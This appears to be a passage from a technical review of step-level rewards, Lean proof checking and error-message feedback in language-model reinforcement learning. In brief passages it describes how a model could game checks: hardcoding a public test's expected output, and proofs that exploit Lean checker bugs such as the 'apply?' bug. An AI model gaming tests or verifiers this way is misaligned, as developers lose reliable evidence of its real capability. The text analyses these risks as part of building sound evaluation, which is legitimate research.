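The central experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH problems with numeric answers. Each update used eight problems, with eight attempts of up to 380 tokens at each. For the Monte Carlo reward, the researchers cut every attempt at five fixed points and had the policy write four continuations from each cut. Each of the six segments received credit equal to the change in the share of right answers from its start to its end. The researchers added this credit to the ordinary GRPO advantage, so it had the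 form that Jia and colleagues' second theorem supports.

After the same number of updates, the model trained with the Monte Carlo reward was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than the one trained on outcomes alone. But it was 14.3 points less accurate at the same number of tokens and 7.8 points less accurate at the same training time. The equal-token result was a preregistered main result, and the deficit was 14.9 points in a repeat with 12 new runs. The other two comparisons were exploratory.

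The reversal happens because the continuations use most of the tokens. Each attempt has 20 continuations that are on average half its length, so together they use about as many tokens as 10 extra attempts, or 91% of the total (10 parts in 11). Within a budget of 12.25 million tokens, the Monte Carlo reward allowed 50 updates and outcome-only training allowed 584. Each Monte Carlo update was slightly better, but not nearly enough to make up for having 534 fewer of them.

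The gap is smaller when the runs are compared at equal training time, because a continuation takes less time than its token count suggests. The computer can generate many continuations at once, and the policy never trains on them. Using up the token budget took 0.14 hours with the Monte Carlo reward and 0.43 hours without it. The 7.8-point comparison stops the outcome-only run after 0.14 hours, about a third of the way through. Outcome-only training was already ahead by then in all 12 runs.

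Fewer continuations made the reward cheaper without making it much noisier. These are the results from the 12 new runs, with accuracy differences measured against outcome-only training:

| Continuations per cut | Share of tokens spent on them | Updates within the budget | Difference at equal updates | Difference at equal tokens | Difference at equal training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (outcome only) | 0% | 599 | – | – | – |
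| 1 | 70% | 163 | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| 2 | 83% | 92 | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 4 | 91% | 50 | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |

The deficit at equal tokens also appeared on the three other Qwen models (8 to 10 points) and on GSM8K (9.8 points). Even the lead at equal updates depended on the details of training. In a separate experiment with a higher learning rate, giving the Monte Carlo reward a low weight made no difference larger than 3 points, and giving it a high weight lowered the score by 12.4 points.

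### Cheaper estimates and reused samples

To avoid continuations, the researchers then fitted a critic, a simple statistical model that predicts the chance of success from the policy's internal activations partway through an attempt. Crediting each segment with the change in this prediction gave accuracy within 2 points of outcome-only training at equal tokens. Using the prediction as a baseline instead gave a gain of 0.7 points, but only at the last evaluation. Fitting the critic added almost a quarter to the training time, so at equal time the two versions trailed outcome-only training by 1.2 and 0.7 points.

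Another option is to reuse samples, which gets more training out of the tokens already generated. In pilots with three runs each, this raised accuracy with the four-continuation reward by 7.7 points at equal tokens and lowered accuracy with outcome-only training by 5.9 points. The gap narrowed considerably, so the researchers ran a larger test that gave the step rewards at least as much training time as outcome-only GRPO needed to use up its token budget. They also raised the length limit for each attempt to 768 tokens.

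None of the four variants scored higher. The variant with four continuations per cut trailed by 3.3 points. Another, which also trained on the continuations, trailed by 5.2 because the large amount of extra text slowed each update. A variant modelled on VinePPO, an earlier method that estimates the value of each step from continuations, took four optimisation steps on every batch and trailed by 1.1 points. The variant with one continuation per cut also trailed by 1.1, but with only eight runs that difference could be due to chance.

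Singh and colleagues also examined a popular shortcut for judging a reward, which is to measure how well its update points toward higher accuracy on a fixed batch. By this test, the four-continuation reward was 1.56 times as efficient as outcome-only GRPO per update but 0.145 times as efficient per token. The test can therefore predict the reversal if it accounts for tokens. But its accuracy predictions were 0.8 to 1.8 points too high for all five rewards they checked, and errors of that size are as large as the gains a developer would be looking for.

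The 380-token limit on attempts probably exaggerated the central result. It cut off 73% of the untrained model's attempts, so the policy also had to learn to finish in time, and outcome-only training had far more updates in which to learn this. With a 768-token limit, the four-continuation reward trailed outcome-only training by 6.6 points at equal tokens, down from 14.3.

It is unclear how the comparison would turn out for attempts of many thousands of tokens. Locating an error should be more valuable in attempts that long, but the compute needed can also rise. With four continuations after every step of a 40-step solution, generating the continuations would take about 78 times as much compute as generating the solution. The researchers also adapted published methods instead of reproducing them. The original VinePPO, with nine continuations at every step, reached PPO's peak accuracy in as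 little as a third of the time, though in a different training set-up.

The continuations here came from the policy itself, whereas Setlur and colleagues had argued that they should come from a different model. The budget tests also didn't include a PRM trained in advance, which needs no continuations while the policy trains. The experiment therefore measures the compute used by one kind of step reward, but not the overhead that DeepSeek complained of. Where step feedback takes almost no compute, as with a proof checker, the objection about overhead largely disappears.

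### Spending the effort on choosing problems

The same study found that predictions of success can also be used, with less compute, to choose which problems to train on. In a group of eight attempts, the chance that all are right or all are wrong is under 1% for a problem that the policy solves half the time, and 43% for one that it solves 90% of the time. Before each update, a filter predicted the policy's success rate on 24 problems without generating any text. The policy then trained on the six with predictions closest to 50% and two others chosen at random.

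At equal tokens, the filter raised accuracy by 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B and by 0.8 on Qwen2.5-1.5B. At equal training time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5. The gains held up in new runs and on 1,543 problems that no earlier study had used. Choosing at random among the same 24 candidates did not reproduce them. The other four models showed no significant gain on the same problems.

The filter increased the share of groups with both right and wrong attempts by 8 to 19 points in every setting at the standard learning rate, but accuracy rose in only some of them, so the arithmetic about uniform groups doesn't explain where the filter helped. The gains appeared where the policy was more likely to fail than to succeed on the average candidate problem, so that the filter steered training toward easier problems. This rule correctly predicted the results of five of six preregistered tests, although four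 of the five correct predictions were of no gain. DAPO's method, which generates attempts and then discards uniform groups, lost 1.8 points because the discarded attempts used part of the budget.

The filter mostly speeds up early learning. When Qwen3-0.6B trained for twice as long, the filter's lead over plain GRPO shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5. Doubling the initial learning rate alone brought plain GRPO within half a point of the filter on both models.

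### Partial credit when right answers are rare

Step rewards did better than final-answer rewards in a smaller experiment from July 2026. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K. The model reached 63.73% with step rewards and 53.75% with rewards for the final answer.

Their step rewards needed no continuations. GSM8K comes with worked solutions, so a program compared each of the model's calculations with those in the reference solution. The reward was the share that matched, with a penalty for solutions that had more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. If a model calculates 4 × 7 = 28, then 28 + 12 = 50 and 50 ÷ 4 = 12.50 for the ticket problem, it gets a third of the reward, but it would get nothing if only the final answer were checked.

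The improvement likely comes from the finer grading, which gives a weak model something to learn from when all its answers are wrong. Suppose four attempts have wrong answers but match 0, 1, 1 and 2 of three calculations. An answer check gives all of them an advantage of zero, while scoring by the share of calculations matched gives them advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The improvement can't come from identifying which steps were wrong, because the score, although it depends on the steps, is a single number for the whole attempt.

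The comparison was uneven because the step reward used information from written solutions that the answer check didn't have, and a reference solution takes far more work to write than an answer. The model trained on step rewards also wrote longer solutions, which used more tokens per update. On 45 questions that Palandye and colleagues examined more closely, only 22% of the step-trained model's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the model trained on answers. A mixed reward with 90% of the weight on steps raised this share to 60% and reached 61.10% accuracy on the full test. With 90% of the weight on the answer, accuracy was 49.30%, lower than with the answer alone.

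A month later, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, varied how often the starting model succeeded. One of their tasks was to produce an exact film quotation, which Qwen3-1.7B did in about 0.5% of attempts. Rewarding only exact matches raised this to 10%. Giving partial credit, based on how few letters would have to change, raised it to nearly 50%. This, too, was a graded score for the whole attempt. Qwen2-7B, which started at 3.5%, reached 99.9% without partial credit.

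The other task was a single problem from the 2025 AIME, which asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. One way to solve it is to factor the left side into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y) and count the pairs that make each factor zero, which gives 67 and 51. The pair (0, 0) appears in both counts, so the total is 117. A response can get the factoring right and still miscount. A language model judge gave partial credit for reaching any of five key parts of a correct solution, with larger rewards for later parts.

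| Reward for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Right answers to the problem |
|---|---|
| No training | 3.92% |
| Right answer only | 10.2% |
| Partial credit for steps | 92.2% |

The policy combined partial solutions into complete ones that it had almost never produced before, which is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than make a model's existing successes more frequent. The result is weaker evidence for step rewards in ordinary training, because the researchers designed the reward around one problem and tested the model on the same one. A developer training on thousands of problems would need a judge that recognises useful progress on all of them.

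Clay and colleagues also started training from a version of the model that they had trained not to give the correct answer. Its average reward for partial progress rose to about 0.6, but it still solved the problem in none of 128 attempts.

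## The Lean proof checker as a judge of single proof steps

Monte Carlo step rewards take a lot of compute because the policy has to generate many continuations. A proof checker can judge a step without continuations. In Lean, a proof usually consists of tactics, which are commands that transform the goals, the statements still to be proved. The facts available for proving a goal are its hypotheses. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

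*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a short example in which the line y = −3x + 5 moves down three units and the task is to show that its new equation is y = −3x + 2. The formal statement contains a function y and a hypothesis h that gives the function's formula, −3x + 5. The three lines of the proof are "intro x", "rw [h]" and "ring". After each line, Lean displays what is left to prove, written here in ordinary notation.

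| Tactic | What it does | Goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | for every real x, y(x) − 3 = −3x + 2 |
| intro x | picks an arbitrary x | y(x) − 3 = −3x + 2 |
| rw [h] | replaces y with its formula | (−3x + 5) − 3 = −3x + 2 |
| ring | does the algebra | none |

Without the second line, "ring" couldn't finish the proof, because it would treat y(x) as an unknown quantity, and Lean would report an unsolved goal. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that if every tactic succeeds, Lean turns them into a single formal object, the proof term, which the kernel checks.

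### Valid tactics that don't help

A tactic is valid if Lean can apply it to the current goals and hypotheses, but a valid tactic may not bring the proof any closer to completion. For example, a model could add the fact 2 + 2 = 4 to the hypotheses before calling "ring", and Lean would accept the added step although it leaves the goal unchanged.

A valid tactic can make a proof impossible to finish. Suppose x = 2 and the goal is "x = 1 or x = 2". The tactic "left" commits the proof to the first alternative. Lean accepts it, and the new goal is x = 1, which is false.

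Conversely, *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) points out that a mathematically true step can be unusable for the current goal, for example because it refers to objects that the proof hasn't introduced. Lean judges the validity of a tactic much more reliably than a learned PRM does, but it doesn't estimate the chance of finishing the proof, as a Monte Carlo label does.

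### LeanListener: rewarding one tactic at a time

In *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving*, Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues (2025) used Lean's verdicts to train ReProver, an existing model that writes one tactic at a time. ReProver proposes several tactics for the current state of a proof, and a search program tries them in Lean and continues from the most probable valid ones. Many of ReProver's failures involved tactics that had syntax errors or didn't apply to the current state, and testing these left less time for more promising tactics.

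The new method, LeanListener, works through human-written proofs. At each state, the model proposes eight tactics, and Lean runs each one from that state. If the human's tactic isn't among the eight, the program adds it as a ninth. GRPO then compares the tactics' rewards. Training moves to the next state in the human proof, so the model never has to finish a proof during training.

An invalid tactic gets a reward of 0. A valid one gets

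R = 2 × ln(1 + e^(d/2))

where d is the number of goals before the tactic minus the number after it.

| Result of the tactic | d | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Closes one goal | 1 | 1.95 |
| Leaves the number of goals unchanged | 0 | 1.39 |
| Turns one goal into two | −1 | 0.95 |
| Invalid | – | 0 |

Suppose four of the eight tactics are invalid, three leave the number of goals unchanged and one closes a goal. The advantages are −0.98 for each invalid tactic, +0.80 for each tactic that leaves the number unchanged and +1.51 for the one that closes a goal. GRPO therefore makes all the valid tactics more likely, even one that only adds the fact that 2 + 2 = 4. The reward also ranks that useless tactic above proof by induction, because induction replaces one goal with two (the base case and the inductive step). Yet induction is often the natural way to prove a statement about all whole numbers.

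The researchers compared GRPO with DPO, which trained on pairs of tactics, one accepted by Lean and one rejected. For offline DPO, they generated all 251,000 pairs in advance with the original ReProver. In the online versions of both methods, a copy of the model being trained generated new tactics, and the researchers updated this copy every 50 training steps. The ranges in the table cover different ways of choosing the pairs.

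| Training | Valid tactics among the top eight | States with no valid tactic | Average tactic length (tokens) | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ReProver) | 40.77% | 12.74% | 22 | 52.76% |
| Online GRPO (LeanListener) | 51.01% | 7.44% | 20 | 53.21% |
| Online DPO | 44.75% | 11.88% | 27 | 50–51% |
| Offline DPO | 35–38% | 29–32% | 111–116 | 31–36% |

Offline DPO made the model worse even at writing valid tactics, the skill it was meant to improve. Rajaee and colleagues believe that length and validity happened to be correlated in the preference pairs, which biased the model toward long tactics that weren't necessarily useful. Lean never checked the long tactics the model began to write during offline training. In online training, they could appear in later pairs as rejected examples, which probably limited the damage.

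Online DPO produced more valid tactics than ReProver but proved fewer theorems. GRPO did better on both measures, but it also used the goal counts, which DPO did not. So the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the goal counts and how much from the training method.

### Why more valid tactics proved so few extra theorems

With GRPO, the share of valid tactics rose by 10 percentage points, but the share of theorems proved rose by only 0.45 points, and the paper gives no error range for that gain. On a harder test set, with theorems that rely on less familiar results, the share proved rose by 0.25 points, from 40.86% to 41.11%.

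The search already discards invalid tactics. The average number of valid tactics in eight proposals rose from 3.3 before training to 4.1 afterwards. The extra valid tactics save time, but they can't complete a proof if none leads towards one. The timing results fit this explanation. LeanListener proved the same number of theorems as ReProver in up to 20% less time, but the two totals were close by the end of the ten-minute limit. Its proofs also tended to have fewer steps.

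The reward also reflects only the immediate effect of each tactic. LeanListener failed on just one of the theorems that ReProver had proved in a single step, but it failed on more of those that needed longer proofs. Rajaee and colleagues suggest looking further ahead during training. Doing so could distinguish a useful induction from a pointless extra fact, but it would need more computation.

### Combining Lean's step reports with the final result

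In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) kept the reward for a finished proof and added scores for its tactics. Their policy writes a complete proof, and a program splits it into tactics and matches them with Lean's error messages. Lean has to check the proof anyway, so scoring the tactics adds almost no computation.

If the proof succeeds, every tactic in it scores 1. If it fails, the tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the tactic with the first error and all later ones score −0.1. Everything after the first error counts as wrong because the model wrote it as a continuation of an invalid proof. This rule can penalize correct steps in proofs with separate branches. For instance, if the base case of an induction contains an error, the rule also marks a correct proof of the inductive step as wrong.

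The method computes a tactic's advantage by subtracting the share of the group's attempts that succeeded. It adds the result only to the tactic's first token, which is normally part of its name, such as "intro" or "apply". Kim and Yun reason that the choice of this token largely determines the strategy that follows. Every token also receives the usual GRPO advantage for the whole attempt.

Suppose one of four attempts succeeds, so the group mean is 0.25. One of the failed proofs has five tactics, and the first error is in the third. The usual GRPO advantage for every token in that proof is −0.58.

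| Tactic | Lean's report | Score | Step advantage | Total on first token | Total on other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | valid | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.88 | −0.58 |
| 2 | valid | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.88 | −0.58 |
| 3 | error | −0.10 | −0.35 | −0.93 | −0.58 |
| 4 and 5 | after the error | −0.10 | −0.35 | −0.93 | −0.58 |

The location of the error changes the advantage by only 0.05, and the two valid tactics still get a substantial penalty. Whether the proof succeeds matters far more. Each tactic in the successful attempt has a step advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, which is 1.05 higher than for a valid tactic in the failed proof. Most of the step reward therefore repeats the final result, with extra weight on the names of the tactics.

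Lean's step reports matter more when all four attempts fail, because the usual advantages are then zero. The step advantages are −0.05 before the first error and −0.10 from that error onward, so training can still make the failing tactics less likely, although it also slightly penalizes the valid ones.

### Small gains over rewarding the final result

Kim and Yun trained two provers with 7 billion parameters, STP-Lean and a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, on 10,000 theorems. They tested both on MiniF2F, a set of formalised competition problems, and on ProofNet, which contains exercises from undergraduate textbooks. The figures are the percentages of problems solved in at least one of 64 attempts, with standard deviations.

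| Training reward | STP-Lean, MiniF2F | STP-Lean, ProofNet | DeepSeek, MiniF2F | DeepSeek, ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 19.1 ± 0.4 | 57.2 ± 0.2 | 17.7 ± 0 |
| Final result only | 57.9 ± 0.5 | 19.0 ± 0.3 | 57.4 ± 0.4 | 17.6 ± 0.8 |
| Tactic scores only | 56.8 ± 0.6 | 17.9 ± 0.8 | 57.8 ± 1.0 | 17.6 ± 0.3 |
| Both combined | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 19.0 ± 0.3 | 57.8 ± 0.4 | 18.5 ± 0.3 |

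The combined reward's clearest lead over rewarding only the final result is 1.3 points, for STP-Lean on MiniF2F. STP-Lean's two ProofNet scores are equal. DeepSeek's score ranges overlap on both tests, and its 0.9-point lead on ProofNet amounts to fewer than two of the 186 problems. But the combined reward also led by 0.8 to 1.4 points in all four comparisons with 32 attempts, so a small benefit seems likely.

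Training on tactic scores alone did worse than the combination in three of the four columns and equally well in the fourth. Kim and Yun attribute this to the lack of a global objective. But the tactic scores still depend partly on the final result, because a tactic scores 1 only if the whole proof succeeds.

The researchers then changed parts of the method and retrained STP-Lean. These are again percentages solved with 64 attempts.

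| Version | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| Later tactics don't automatically count as wrong | 58.2 ± 0.7 | 18.3 ± 0.3 |
| Same penalty before and after the first error | 58.7 ± 0.8 | 18.1 ± 0.6 |
| Group mean not subtracted | 57.4 ± 0.7 | 18.3 ± 0.5 |
| Step advantage on every token | 57.8 ± 0.7 | 18.1 ± 0.8 |
| Step advantage on the last token | 57.5 ± 0.6 | 17.7 ± 0.5 |
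| Each tactic also credited for later ones | 57.5 ± 0.2 | 18.6 ± 0.3 |

The version with equal penalties is the most informative about step supervision because it gives every tactic in a failed proof the same score, with no information about where the error was. It still solved 58.7% of MiniF2F, within the error range of the full method, and with 32 attempts it solved slightly more than the full method (57.7% against 57.1%). On ProofNet it was about a point worse with either number of attempts. Locating the error may have helped on ProofNet, but it explains little of the gain on MiniF2F.

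Which tokens in a tactic get the credit seems to matter at least as much. Spreading the step advantage over all of the tactic's tokens lowered the MiniF2F score to 57.8%, about the same as training on the final result alone. The best method here may work partly by training harder on the choice of tactic.

### When the error comes long after the wrong turn

One of Kim and Yun's failed proofs shows that the first error Lean reports may not reveal everything wrong with a proof. The problem, from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, asks for all functions f on the integers that satisfy f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). Their trained model substituted nine pairs of small numbers for a and b and simplified the resulting equations. It then called "omega", a tactic for linear arithmetic with integers, which can't handle a goal about an unknown function, so Lean reported an error.

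The substitutions were all valid, so the method gave them the milder penalty. But the model had settled on an unproductive approach long before it called "omega". Making that call less likely might only lead it to end the same approach with another tactic.

A Monte Carlo reward could in principle detect the earlier problem, because continuations from those lines would rarely finish the proof. But it would again require compute to generate the continuations, and on a problem this hard the policy might also fail from a good starting point.

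### Why checking the whole proof also checks its steps

Lean rejects any proof that relies on an invalid step, though it can accept one that contains useless steps. In the ticket problem, a model reached the right total through two wrong calculations that cancelled each other out. Lean would reject the line 4 × 7 = 26, whatever came after it.

One of the main arguments for process supervision, that checking the answer can reward bad reasoning, doesn't apply to a correctly checked formal proof. The remaining benefit of step rewards is credit assignment, which makes Kim and Yun's small gains less surprising.

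Ji and colleagues found that more detailed rewards sometimes gave slightly worse results. They started from a prover that solved 63.1% of MiniF2F with 32 attempts per problem. Training it on success or failure, while letting it revise a proof after an error message, raised this to 68.4%. They then tried three additional rewards, which they gave only to successful proofs.

| Reward | MiniF2F |
|---|---|
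| Success or failure only | 68.4% |
| + number of tactics | 69.2% |
| + use of powerful automatic tactics | 68.0% |
| + share of goals closed by each tactic | 67.2% |

The last of these rewards has the same weakness as LeanListener's goal count. A tactic that closes one of two goals scores 0.5, while an induction that turns one goal into two scores 0, the same as a tactic that changes nothing. The reward for the number of tactics is harder to interpret, because the text presents shorter proofs as better but the printed formula gives longer proofs more reward.

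These results don't directly contradict Kim and Yun's. Each additional reward was added into a single score for the whole proof, so it couldn't credit particular tactics. Failed proofs didn't receive it, so it also couldn't distinguish one failed proof from another. The paper gives no error ranges for these figures, and differences of about one point could easily be noise.

The plain reward was also unusually informative in this experiment. Ji and colleagues trained only on problems that the starting model had solved in one eighth to one half of its attempts, with 24 attempts per problem in each update. Even at a success rate of one eighth, all 24 attempts fail only 4% of the time. With four attempts, as in Kim and Yun's experiment, all of them fail 59% of the time. Step rewards can probably help more when successful proofs are rare.

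### What has to surround the kernel

The guarantee also depends on how the training program calls Lean. Lean's placeholder "sorry" lets a person leave a gap in a proof and continue working. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the editor's usual sign of success rules out a "sorry" in the theorem itself but not in the earlier results it uses. A separate command exposes such gaps by listing everything the proof assumes without proof.

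The Lean manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, which may exploit bugs or alter notation to mislead the user. For both, it recommends a program called comparator. The developer writes the theorem in a trusted file, and comparator checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that theorem without forbidden assumptions. Comparator builds the proof in an isolated environment and can check it with several independently written kernels.

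Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using the strictest available checks in reinforcement learning. They trace the unverified DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs to a bug in the search tactic "apply?" in versions of Lean before 4.20. Kim and Yun, like Ji and colleagues, used version 4.9, which had the bug. An experiment's reward therefore depends on more than the correctness of the kernel, though their models may not have exploited the bug.

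### Whether the theorem means what it should

None of these checks covers the meaning of the formal statement, which Schiller treats as a separate question from whether a proof follows the rules and whether the checking software works properly. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a library defines "IsPrime" to mean a prime number greater than 3. Lean can then verify that every such number leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. Someone who takes the name literally would conclude that this holds for all primes, but it is false for 2 and 3.

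Sometimes the original problem is already wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found an example in ProverBench, a set of formalised problems, about the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. The task is to prove that x + u√3, where u = y − 2x, is always a power of 2 + √3, but x and u have been swapped. For the solution x = 1 and y = 4, u is 2, so the correct expression, u + x√3, equals 2 + √3. The expression in the problem equals 1 + 2√3, which isn't a power of 2 + √3. The Lean version has the same mistake and also omits the definition of u, so no correct prover can solve it.

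When Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested provers on corrected benchmark problems, they found that faulty statements had raised some provers' scores and lowered others. At least five versions of MiniF2F are in wide use, and researchers often don't identify which one they tested. Comparisons within one experiment are therefore more reliable than comparisons between papers.

Translation errors can also enter the training data. Ji and colleagues used a language model to translate their training problems into Lean and kept only those that the prover sometimes solved. This removed statements the prover could never prove, but a translation that accidentally made a problem easier could still pass. Such errors may do little harm to training, since an altered theorem can still be good practice. They matter more when someone relies on the finished proof as an answer to the original question.

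*Lean Atlas* (2026) uses the term "semantic hallucination" for a formal statement that passes Lean's type checker, and may have a complete proof, but means something different from the original. Its examples include errors that a mathematician encountered while formalising problems posed by Paul Erdős, such as missing assumptions and reformulations that changed the problem. People can compare a short statement with its source, but they also have to check the definitions it uses, and the definitions behind those. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* notes that this checking becomes impractical as libraries grow, and that a complete review of one version would not cover later updates.

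## Returning error messages to the model while it writes code and proofs

A checker can report the line where a proof failed or the output of a failed test, but a pass-or-fail reward uses very little of this. If the developer returns the checker's report to the model, the model can revise its work and submit it again until the work passes or the attempts run out.

Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, give an example in which a model has to find the largest possible remainder when a is divided by b. Both numbers must lie between two given whole numbers, l and r, and b can't be larger than a. This was the core of the model's first program, where // divides and rounds down and % gives the remainder:

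```python
if r // 2 + 1 >= l:
    print(r // 2)
else:
    print(r % l)
```

For l = 8 and r = 26, the first program printed r // 2, which is 13, but the right answer is 12, the remainder of 26 divided by 14. The error message listed the outputs for four pairs of numbers, and only this one was wrong, by 1. A bare "fail" would not have distinguished this error from a crash, a timeout or a solution to the wrong problem. The second program tried every possible b, which would have taken about two minutes on one of the inputs, and the model got a message that it ran too long. The third program printed the remainder of r divided by r // 2 + 1 and passed every test.

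### RLEF: training a model to revise its programs

In October 2024, base models were poor at revising code in response to error messages. Gehring and colleagues at Meta trained two Llama 3.1 models to do this, using competitive programming problems from the CodeContests dataset. Each model could write up to three programs per problem. After each program, the system ran a few public tests and, if any failed, added the results to the prompt. Once a program passed the public tests or the model had made its third attempt, hidden tests determined the reward.

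The reward was +1 if the last program passed all the tests, public and hidden, and −1 if it failed any. Each response without valid code received a penalty of 0.2. The error messages changed what the model wrote next, but the reward still depended almost entirely on the final result.

The training method, PPO, gave every token in a response the same advantage, which is the reward still to come minus a prediction of that reward. Suppose the prediction is −0.4 before the first program and −0.6 before the second, and the second passes, earning a reward of 1. Before normalisation, the advantage is +1.4 for the first program's tokens and +1.6 for the second's. Training therefore reinforces a failed first program if the model later fixes it.

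Hidden tests were necessary because the error messages include the expected outputs. A model could pass a public test without solving the problem by writing a program that prints 12 whenever it receives 8 and 26. This would have been easy because the problems used for evaluation typically had only one public test. Such a program fails the hidden tests and earns −1.

The table gives the percentage of test problems solved with a budget of three programs.

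| Model | Three independent programs | Up to three programs, with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after RLEF | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after RLEF | 30.3 | 40.1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 25.3 | 24.3 |

The differences between the columns are more informative than these solve rates themselves, which are now mostly of historical interest. The paper's text gives 38.0 instead of 40.1 for the larger model. Before training, error messages helped about as much as starting over, and the Llama models often submitted the same program again. After training, the messages added 6 to 10 points.

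The researchers also tried training both models to imitate the final, correct programs in 313,639 successful conversations from the 70-billion-parameter model. Neither model improved, with the larger one solving 27.2% of the test problems and the smaller one 10.0%.

### Repairing a program or just writing another

A model with three attempts could also do better just by varying its programs more. To test this, Gehring and colleagues gave the trained models false messages, produced by running a wrong solution to an unrelated problem. A conversation still ended when a program passed the real public tests.

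With false messages, the models repaired far fewer programs and were less likely to solve a problem in a single conversation. The gap widened as the researchers allowed more attempts. But the chance that at least one of ten conversations succeeded fell only slightly. So the models were using the messages, but they had also learned to try different programs, which helps even if the message is irrelevant.

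In another control, the researchers trained the smaller model without test messages. It solved 10.9% of the test problems, compared with 16.0% for the full method. That gap probably overstates the value of the messages, because this version always had to write three programs, even if an earlier one passed the public tests, so it may sometimes have replaced a correct program with a wrong one.

The advantage also shrank when the model could write and submit more programs. With 100 programs per problem and ten submissions, training raised the larger model's solve rate only from 50.3% to 54.5%. For a fixed number of programs, conversations of five attempts worked best, and conversations of ten brought no further benefit.

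### Goedel-Prover-V2: learning to repair proofs

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, applied the same cycle to Lean proofs. Their models first imitated examples of repaired proofs, some from the much larger DeepSeek-Prover-V2. In the reinforcement learning that followed, half of the inputs were theorems to prove from scratch and half were failed proofs with Lean's error messages. Each repair was a separate task, so a failed proof, unlike a failed program in RLEF, couldn't get credit for a later success.

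With 32 attempts per problem, up to two rounds of repair raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on MiniF2F from 88.1% to 90.4%. On PutnamBench, a set of 644 university competition problems, the number solved rose from 43 to 57. Removing Lean's messages from the repair prompts lowered the MiniF2F score significantly, so the model needed the messages as well as the failed proof to get the full gain.

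However, an attempt with two repairs uses more computation than one without. Li, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *EconProver* that comparisons should count all the tokens a model generates, including those in repairs. If every attempt needed both repairs and all responses were equally long, 32 attempts with repair would use as many tokens as 96 without it. The model scored 89.8% with 64 plain attempts and 90.5% with 128, so in this worst case repair would have almost no advantage on MiniF2F.

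The advantage of repair is much clearer in a longer experiment. With up to five repairs per attempt and room for longer prompts, the model scored 92.7% with 32 attempts, using at most 192 responses per problem. Without repair, it scored 92.2% with both 4,096 and 8,192 attempts.

### Turning a message into a score for each token

RLEF and Goedel-Prover-V2 put the message in the prompt but still train on the final result. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the message to work out which tokens were wrong. Their method, SDPO, runs the same model twice on an attempt it has already written, once with the original prompt and once with the message added. The advantage of each token is

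A_t = log[π(y_t | x, f, y_<t) / π(y_t | x, y_<t)]

where x is the problem, f is the message, y_t is the token and y_<t is the part of the attempt before it. A token that becomes less likely once the model has read the message gets a negative advantage. The formula resembles the implicit step reward that Yuan and colleagues derived, but that reward compares two sets of parameters, while SDPO compares two prompts.

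In one example, a model has to write a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n. It writes "range(1, n + 1)" and gets the feedback "Don't include n." The table uses made-up probabilities for the token that follows "range(1, n".

| Next token | Probability without the message | Probability with the message | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | 0.90 | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| ) | 0.08 | 0.85 | +2.36 |

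SDPO scores likely alternatives as well as the token the model wrote, so it also raises the probability of closing the bracket. The earlier tokens get advantages near zero if the error message doesn't change their probabilities. GRPO would penalize every token equally, or none if every attempt in the group had failed. SDPO only recalculates probabilities for existing text, so it doesn't need to generate continuations, as Monte Carlo rewards do.

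On 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. It matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. Training and validation used the same problems, but training used only half of each problem's tests while validation used all of them. The figures therefore measure progress on practised problems more than skill at new ones.

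The error messages account for only part of the gain. If another attempt in the group was correct, SDPO showed it to the model as well. After 60 updates, accuracy was 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with correct attempts alone and 48.3% with both. Adding the failed attempt to the prompt as well lowered accuracy to 44.5%, because it biased the model toward what it had already written.

Error messages matter most when no attempt has succeeded. Hübotter and colleagues used SDPO to train the model separately on each of nine problems that it almost never solved in 64 attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for independent sampling and 35.6% for keeping the messages in the prompt without training. The researchers excluded problems that no method solved, so all three figures are higher than they would be on a random set of such problems.

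SDPO depends on the model's ability to interpret error messages. It did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the researchers warn that uninformative or misleading messages could prevent learning.

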